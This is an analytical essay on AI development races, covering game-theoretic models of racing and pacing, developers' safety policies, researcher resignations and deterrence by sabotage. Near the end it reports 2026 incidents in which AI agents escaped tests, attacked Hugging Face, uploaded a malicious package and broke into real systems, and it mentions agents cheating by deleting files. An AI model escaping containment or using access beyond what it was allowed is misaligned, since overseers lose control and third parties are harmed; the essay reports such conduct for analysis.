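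The case for restraint therefore depends on influencing the rival. Suppose the payoff numbers are real amounts and the rival is certain to race if this actor does. Racing is then worth 1, and holding back is worth more only if it reduces the rival's chance of racing to less than two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would have a substantial effect, because an actor that races convinces its rivals that they must race too. They also recommend international agreements and consider deterrence, either of which could change the payoffs.

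The paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, because it treats such a rival as unrealistic. But a developer that believes powerful AI is coming regardless is very close to believing that its rivals will race in any case. So the paper challenges Anthropic's first premise more than the reasoning that follows from it. Its evidence that no race to AGI was under way, such as low government investment and the free movement of staff between companies, dates from July 2025 and concerns states more than companies.

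The payoffs would probably differ for two American companies. Anthropic would presumably mind losing to OpenAI less than the United States would mind military domination by China. If the payoff for losing is above 1, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to race. The same is true if a race could end in human extinction and that counts as worse than losing, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise but set aside. The argument for leading therefore depends heavily on whom a developer expects to lose to, and is strongest when the rival is an authoritarian state.

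### Leaving or staying

People at the leading developers disagree about whether being in front makes AI safer. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". If he is right, a company cannot race now and be careful later, because racing will already have made it less careful.

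Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which is good evidence that he was sincere. He was less well placed to judge Anthropic's safety decisions. paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon had joined the company only in July and did not work on alignment.

Colleagues who stayed supported much of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He and Coxon differ mainly on the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wants only to pace development.

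David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. His job gave him a closer view of safety work than Coxon had. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked safety-minded staff to resign. He rejects each company's claim that it must be first because only it would use AI morally, and he thinks none is prepared to build AI safely. In his view, the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with shipping the next model. He invites researchers to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

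The best case for staying starts from Bengio's concession that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. They can study models the public has never seen, object before a release, and warn people about what they find. Coxon's warning was more convincing because Hubinger and Marks could confirm parts of it from inside. LawZero has far less money; Canada and Germany recently committed more than $200 million to it, about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Critics mentioned in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* worry that Bengio's safer design will arrive too late to matter.

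Staff also face the companies' dilemma on a smaller scale. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. For one researcher, "it will happen regardless" is almost certainly true, because no company stops when one person resigns. It is less clear if hundreds of researchers leave together, since developers compete hard for a limited supply of talent. But if only the most careful people answered Bengio's call, the companies might keep building at nearly the same speed with fewer people to object.

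Staying at a company helps only if objections can change what it does. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. A researcher in that position makes a model safer but has little influence over whether the company uses its lead for safety. Benton chose to join METR, which assesses AI systems from outside the companies. Independent evaluators could check whether a developer was keeping a promise to use its lead for safety, if they had enough access to see how far ahead it was.

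## The argument that seeking advantage through safety is destabilising

The case for leading assumes that a careful developer's safety work makes AI less dangerous. Some researchers think it can make AI more dangerous. Seeking an advantage through safety is destabilising if it gives rivals stronger reasons to hurry, hide their progress or sabotage a competitor, or if it raises the total risk even though each system becomes safer.

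Four claims support this view. Some safety methods make models more useful, which speeds up the race. Developers take more risks when each step seems safer. A developer has little reason to let a rival win just because the rival is safe, since it would still lose. And developers that can't see how capable or safe their rivals are may act on their fears. Each claim describes a separate danger, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

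### Safety methods that make models more useful

The best-known example is training from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system a goal that is hard to write down. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training rewards the system for outputs that the second model rates highly. Christiano hoped this would help align more advanced AI. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and found that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew much more money into the race.

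Christiano answered this criticism in 2023, arguing that simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers, would have worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. He added that without his method, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then advanced it more abruptly. If he is right, the research brought the race forward only a little.

In 2026, for example, safeguards against misuse allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5 to the public after it had restricted Mythos. Such safeguards don't make a model more capable, but they widen its market, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. Work on stopping agents from cheating has a more direct effect, because an agent that deletes another team's files is less useful as well as unsafe. The drop in cheating between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 should make customers more willing to let Anthropic's models work unsupervised.

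The best objection is that researchers can choose methods that improve safety without making models more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls the unwanted gain in general ability a "capabilities externality" and asks researchers to measure it, for example by testing whether a new method also makes a model better at classifying images. More accurate models tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) finds that some methods have made models more robust without making them generally more capable. It also finds that it is hard to predict which safety benchmarks are independent of general ability, so researchers may learn of an externality only after doing the work.

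Choosing only such methods has a drawback, though. As *Alignment Pretraining* notes, developers are more likely to adopt a method if it reduces capability only slightly. Developers, including those that care little about safety, are presumably even more likely to adopt one that improves their product. For example, the industry began training its chatbots from human feedback without being forced to. A method that makes models more useful may therefore speed up the race and still reduce the total danger, if it makes careless developers' models much safer.

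Safety research can also be dual-use in that it helps people who want to do harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give whoever runs an AI system finer control over its behaviour. They want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of this risk, and they propose research on preventing an AI takeover without such fine control. Their argument also bears on how rivals react. A state might have more to fear from an enemy whose AI is aligned, and so serves that enemy's aims, than from one whose AI is misaligned and threatens everybody, including its owner.

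### Safer steps, but more of them

Suppose every major step in AI development, such as a larger training run or a release with fewer restrictions, carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. A developer that takes 10 steps faces a total risk of about 18 percent. A new safety method then halves the risk of each step to 1 percent, and the reassured developer takes 30 steps instead of 10. The total risk rises to about 26 percent. Halving the risk per step reduces the total only if the number of steps less than doubles.

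*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a race can cause a response this strong. In its model, two states compete to use a new technology first. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version its knowledge allows or, from level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a better chance of victory but a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that reaches level 3 can win without any risk, so each has a reason to wait unless it expects the other to win first.

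The table shows what happens when one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and both consider defeat 30 percent as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues work out what the states do at each level of risk, and the last column comes from applying the rules of their model.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
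|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use their most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | Both always use their most powerful version | 6% |

A safety improvement that cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely, and leaves both states worse off by their own standards. Even when that risk falls to 6 percent, the race is more dangerous than it was at 22 percent, because the states no longer wait. These figures are also optimistic, because Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour where the model allows several stable ones.

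The effect depends heavily on enmity, or how much each side minds losing. Bitter enemies use their most powerful versions even when the risk is high, so making those versions safer usually reduces the total risk. Rivals with less enmity hold back at first, but a modest safety improvement can lead them to use their most powerful versions too. Companies presumably mind losing to each other less than hostile states do, so their race should be less dangerous overall, but a safety improvement is more likely to increase the total risk.

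Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results on a powerful technology until they can substantially reduce its risk. Researchers could also work on making a weaker version safer, so that states choose it instead.

A careful developer that pulls ahead can also push its rivals to take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that has fallen behind will gamble on a risky version of the technology if it strongly fears defeat and the version has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more cautious. A lead makes the race safer when the laggard is too weak to have a chance or does not much mind losing. A careful developer would therefore want to be far ahead or roughly level, rather than slightly ahead of a desperate rival.

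The strongest evidence against risk compensation is that people seem to respond to risk much less than the states in the model do. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants were only slightly less careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 10 percent instead of 90. If winners behaved like everyone else, their average chance of a setback was still only about 6 percent in the safer game, compared with 50 percent in the dangerous one. Similarly, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belts saved lives. They found no significant sign of riskier driving, which the economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 would result from making cars safer.

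These comparisons are limited, because an AI developer gains much more from speed than a driver does and decides on each release deliberately. The case of Fable 5 shows that better safeguards can lead directly to wider use. But as a general rule, extra safety research seems more likely to lose some of its benefit and still reduce the danger, as in Gan's model of racing companies, than to increase it overall.

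*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments, companies and the public complacent. It compares this to how decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

### Why a safe rival is not reassuring

A developer may know that its rival is careful and still want to stop it from winning. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first published in December 2025, shows how this can lead both sides to deploy AGI when they expect to lose by it. The model has two states, and the first to deploy becomes the leader. The AGI is safe with probability $\pi$ and is then worth $V$, of which the follower receives a share $S$. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each side $D$. Deployment costs the leader $I$. The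 payoffs are

$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{Follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected cost of disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both, so it cancels out. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

But the leader only breaks even if

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

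Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a disaster costs each side $2 trillion, and the winner takes everything. A state then wants to go first once AGI is worth more than $125 billion, although it breaks even only at $625 billion. If AGI is worth $300 billion, the leader expects to lose $260 billion and the follower $400 billion. Both would rather lead than follow, and both would be better off if nobody deployed. (The figures are invented.)

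The prospect of a worse disaster does not make states more cautious. If the disaster cost each side $4 trillion, the break-even value would rise to $1,125 billion, but states would still want to go first at $125 billion, so the suicide region would widen.

This result depends on the strong assumption that a state that doesn't deploy can be sure its rival will. In the example with a $2 trillion disaster, deploying is the better choice only if the rival is at least 65 percent likely to go ahead otherwise. If the disaster costs twice as much, that figure rises to about 83 percent. So a worse disaster does make states more cautious once they have some doubt about what their rival will do. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if misalignment costs more than the first mover gains. He replies that the study describes players deciding whether to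 start a race, whereas his are already in one.

Another weakness is that Tan's comparison treats the AGI's safety as fixed at the moment of decision, although elsewhere in the model safety improves with more research. If both states waited, they would later face a smaller risk. The comparison leaves out this benefit because it only considers whether a state should lead or follow now.

### The saviour's trap

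Confidence in one's own safety makes the pressure to go first stronger. Suppose a state believes its AGI would be safe with probability $\pi_{self}$, and its rival's with the lower probability $\pi_{rival}$. If the winner takes everything, the gain from leading instead of following becomes

$$\pi_{self}V - I + D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival}).$$

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", meaning the harm a state expects to prevent by keeping its less careful rival from going first. In the example with the $2 trillion disaster, a state that rates its own AGI as 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's as 78 percent would go first once AGI was worth $75 billion, instead of $125 billion. If it rated its rival's AGI at 75 percent, it would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing.

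The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Each side may also believe that it is the safer one, and both then go faster even though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, though Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI first.

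The model implies that a limited AI disaster could intensify the race between developers, even though some people hope it would make them more cautious. If the disaster convinced everyone that the danger was greater than they had thought, a developer that trusted its own safety measures would have even more reason to get ahead of its rivals. Tan thinks such a disaster would slow the race only if it led to new rules that changed what developers could gain or lose.

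The most serious objection to calling this reasoning a trap is that a safer developer does reduce the danger by deploying before its rival. But the danger could fall further if both waited. Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of safety to 90 percent for both. If a developer deploys now, at 80 percent, to stop a rival at 78 percent, the chance of safety is 2 percentage points higher than if the rival had gone first, but 10 points lower than if both had waited. The developer may also be wrong to think it is safer, since a developer's reputation for safety does not always match its test results. An independent comparison could show which developer has the better claim to being safer, but it might also encourage that developer to hurry.

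### What rivals know about each other

Developers rarely know exactly how capable their rivals' best models are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study when more information would make a race safer. They start from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where more safety means less speed and the fastest team always wins, and add an element of luck. State $i$ wins with probability

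$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where $k_i$ is its capability minus its safety level, $k_j$ is the same quantity for its rival, and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. If a state is ahead by 0.1, it has a 52 percent chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 65 percent when $m$ is 6 and 88 percent when $m$ is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners.

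When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut corners to get ahead. If capabilities are secret, a weak state knows only that it is probably behind, and takes risks in case it can still win. In the main example, where states consider a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster, sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer when $m$ is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Luck matters more when $m$ is low, so even close rivals gain little from cutting corners.

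It isn't clear which side of that line AI falls on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive in their final stages, once researchers know what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the United States and Britain were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and spending and secrecy grew. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could create a false sense of certainty. Progress since then makes it more plausible that developers are right to see the race as decisive. If they are, revealing that the contest is close is riskier.

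The paper also draws on the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model, but the paper uses them as chosen illustrations and does not measure how much safety anyone gave up. The missile case is also mainly about the number of weapons, not how safely either side developed them.

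Another result seems especially relevant to AI, because companies that come second also deploy their systems. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, even a careful leader faces danger from its rival's system. Each side's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. In the version where nobody knows any state's capability, and with the same strong enmity as before, the safety level can be 45 percent lower when both systems matter equally than when only the winner's system matters.

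Emery-Xu and colleagues cover uncertainty about capability but not about safety, though the two are hard to separate in practice. When a developer holds back a model for more testing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being careful, has fallen behind or is using the model privately to build a better one. If a rival assumes the developer is using the model privately, it will speed up, even when the delay was meant as restraint. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

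Monitoring would help with this problem, but perhaps not near the end of a race. Tan expects a developer to slow down if it can confirm that its rival is still far from AGI. But a developer that learned its rival was about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system at once. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Rivals that cannot win a race to develop AI may try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI could spy on the project, secretly disrupt its training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because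 every state would know this, none would dare to try for a monopoly. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

On this account, a reputation for safety offers little protection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether the rival lost control of it or used it to dominate them. Better alignment makes loss of control less likely, but the rival could still dominate them. They also doubt that leaders would choose caution on their own, and fear that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

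Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme for good. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre could start a catastrophic war over what might look like harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

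Even a credible threat of sabotage might not be stabilising. Deterrence requires each side to know how far the other has got, so that it neither misses a dangerous project nor attacks a harmless one. But a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its work and spread it across many sites. The security measures that developers count as safety investment protect model weights from theft, but they also make it harder for a rival to monitor a project or intervene in time.

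Describing AI development as a race could also help to cause one. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel forced to start if Americans keep using this language. An American company that says it must win to keep AI safe from China could therefore encourage the competition it fears.

### How much carries over to companies

Most of these results concern states. Stafford and colleagues, Tan, and Emery-Xu and colleagues all model rival countries, and the deterrence proposal is about governments. A company can't legally hack a competitor or bomb its data centre, though it might lose its own if a foreign government attacked.

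The basic trade-offs carry over fairly well to companies. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the information model, described its players as "firms or states". Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can backfire when there are more than two competitors, and when a disaster harms only the side that caused it. Both situations are common among companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a conflict between speed and safety for firms and a similar one for countries.

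Tan's suicide region applies less well to companies, because they can share the prize. In the third quarter, OpenAI earned about 37 percent of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the follower in the earlier example could expect 37 percent of the value of AGI, neither side would want to go first until AGI was worth about $480 billion, almost four times as much as when the winner takes everything. If the follower could expect 44 percent, neither would go first until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. Companies also own parts of their competitors. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, so it would not lose everything if Anthropic won. However, revenue from today's models may be a poor guide to who would profit from AGI, and a winner with overwhelming power might refuse to share.

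Governments can also change what companies stand to lose. Tan proposes that a developer deposit money before it deploys AGI and get it back only if the system proves safe. In the invented example above, where the winner takes everything, a deposit of $200 billion would raise the value at which a developer wants to go first from $125 billion to $175 billion. Eliminating the suicide region would take a deposit of $4 trillion, twice what a disaster would cost each side. Tan accepts that no company could pay that much, but even a much smaller deposit would discourage some premature launches.

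Regulation can also stop risk compensation from cancelling the benefit of safer technology, by limiting how many risky steps a company takes. No authority can limit rival states in this way without their agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between countries. They add that the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. American companies are easier to restrain than rival states only if the American government is willing to restrain them.

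## Holding back when rivals may not

Until a government limits their speed, developers have to decide for themselves when to hold back. A developer can practise unilateral restraint, which means slowing down regardless of what its rivals do. It can make a conditional commitment to hold back only if its rivals show comparable restraint. Or several developers can practise joint pacing, which means limiting their speed together, whether through an agreement, through a law or by matching one another.

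A developer that acts alone bears the whole burden, and in Gan's model it achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. A conditional commitment is less of a burden, but the developer has to know what its rivals are doing. Developers that slow down together can keep their relative positions, but outsiders can still overtake them. Berkowitz reports that Amodei, for this reason, says democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

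Pacing differs from a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development goes, depending on how well security and institutions can cope. He thinks a pause would be a blunder if progress then resumed in worse circumstances. But he says nobody yet knows how pacing would work in practice.

### What company policies say about rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Most of the conditional clauses that developers have written since then loosen the developer's own obligations when a rival is careless.

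Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, came close to unilateral restraint. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, added a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small.

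The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred this flexibility to tying the company to the mast. But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to break free, and a promise to pause is valuable because it commits the company before it wants to keep going.

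Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The footnote in the second version already made an exception for much of this situation, so Anthropic could have kept its commitment and used the exception if a careless rival appeared.

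The current policy makes three promises that depend on what rivals do:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
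- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises leave out what is probably the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then isn't clearly ahead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

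That situation may already exist. The policy defines a highly capable model roughly as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic would therefore struggle to show that no competitor will soon have such a model.

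OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may have changed.

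The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and say that Google's own use of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This reasoning is strongest for protecting model weights, because a thief who can't steal Google's model might steal an equally capable one from another developer.

The policies differ most when a developer doesn't know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because its April 2025 framework lets it reduce them only if it can confirm that a rival has done less. Anthropic need not delay, because its policy requires a delay only if it can show that it is clearly ahead or that its rivals are careful. If every developer adopted OpenAI's policy, though, a single careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above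 its own level.

### When rivals can pace themselves

Developers have more reason to hold back if their rivals will respond by holding back too. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a regulator.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment. Its capability is the total progress it has made so far. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Nothing can go wrong while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm $i$ earns profit at the rate

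$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j},$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

Firms that race always develop at full speed, while the speed of firms that pace depends on their position. If two pacing firms are level and on the threshold, both move at speed $g$, which keeps them on it. If they are level and slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it.

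The results depend on the effective hazard, $\lambda$. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as the actual risk does. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy, and find three regions:

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
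- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The two cutoffs measure what firms give up by slowing down. If both slow from full speed to $g$, each firm's profit growth falls by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If only one slows, its profit growth falls by a larger amount, $(1-g)\alpha$, because it also loses ground to its rival. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone.

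Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. One firm is slightly ahead, exactly on the threshold, and earning $100 million per period. The table shows what its future profits are worth today, calculated from the model's formulas with the discount rate and small lead from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

| Effective hazard | Leader races | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | Leader slows, rival paces once level |
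|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $41.7 million | $37.9 million | $37.0 million |
| 0.9 | $34.5 million | $34.0 million | $37.0 million |
| 1.1 | $32.3 million | $32.7 million | $37.0 million |

The leader does best by racing, whatever its rival does, when the hazard is 0.4, but at 1.1 it gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader that stays at the threshold keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up. When the hazard is high, the leader slows down because this period of safety is worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

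At 0.9, the leader's best choice depends on its rival. It loses $0.5 million by slowing down alone, but gains $2.5 million if the rival slows down too. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival has more than about a 17 percent chance of doing the same. This threshold is low, but it rises quickly with the size of the lead. If the lead were three times as large, the firm would do better to keep racing, even if it were certain that the rival would follow it in slowing down. Although a larger lead gives a careful developer more time for safety, a developer that cares only about profit has more to lose by slowing down.

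Pacing also has to start early enough. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, even a leader following the pacing strategy keeps racing, because it would give up too much growth and remain in danger while waiting for safety to catch up.

### Faster safety progress and hidden models

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. But it may not end racing. If danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also means that racing firms move into danger more slowly, so pacing avoids less danger.

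In the example, racing stops being an equilibrium only if danger rises steeply enough with distance, by about 7.5 per unit when safety advances at half of full speed and 4.8 when it advances at nine-tenths. As safety approaches full speed, the figure falls only to 4. If danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, fast enough safety progress does rule out racing. How much a developer can achieve by funding safety research alone therefore depends on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or suddenly.

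In the middle region, the threat that one firm will race if the other does can sustain pacing. The threat is weaker if a firm takes time to notice that its rival has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm builds a model and when it deploys the model, which is when its rival sees it. During the lag, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot undo.

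The acceptable lag in seeing a rival's progress depends heavily on the danger. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant. With the numbers used earlier, firms can pace at a hazard of 0.9 if the lag is at most about 0.6 periods, where a period is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the lag can be at most about 0.09 periods, so firms have to see each other's progress about seven times as quickly. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing whatever the lag, because they no longer need the threat. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

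The version with hidden models assumes that an AI model endangers nobody until its developer deploys it, but in the incidents of 2026, several models caused harm during tests. The safety threshold also rises at the same speed however much the firms spend on safety, so the analysis can't show whether pacing would lead them to invest more or less in it. Cooperation between firms is not always safe, because in some cases both can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

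### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers lost control of models they were testing. OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

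On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

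In the second pause, OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same, roughly as the model predicts when danger is high enough for a firm to slow down alone. But OpenAI also risked lawsuits and trouble with regulators and customers if its AI models broke into more systems, and that harm would have fallen mostly on OpenAI itself. The pause is therefore little evidence of how long OpenAI would hold back over a danger it shares with everyone else.

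The heads of rival companies endorsed a slower pace on September 12, between the two pauses. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published his essay in the morning, and within an hour Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman agreed shortly after noon. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, followed in the evening and said that the details still needed work. None of the three set a speed or a date in the replies Berkowitz quotes, so a rival could not have told whether the others were keeping their word.

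ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to coordinating the pace of AI development. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true when a company holds back on its own, but an agreement between competitors to limit how fast they develop AI is a harder legal question.

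Amodei also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He argued that such a limit would give up little strategic advantage if it only reduced the pace from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

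### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

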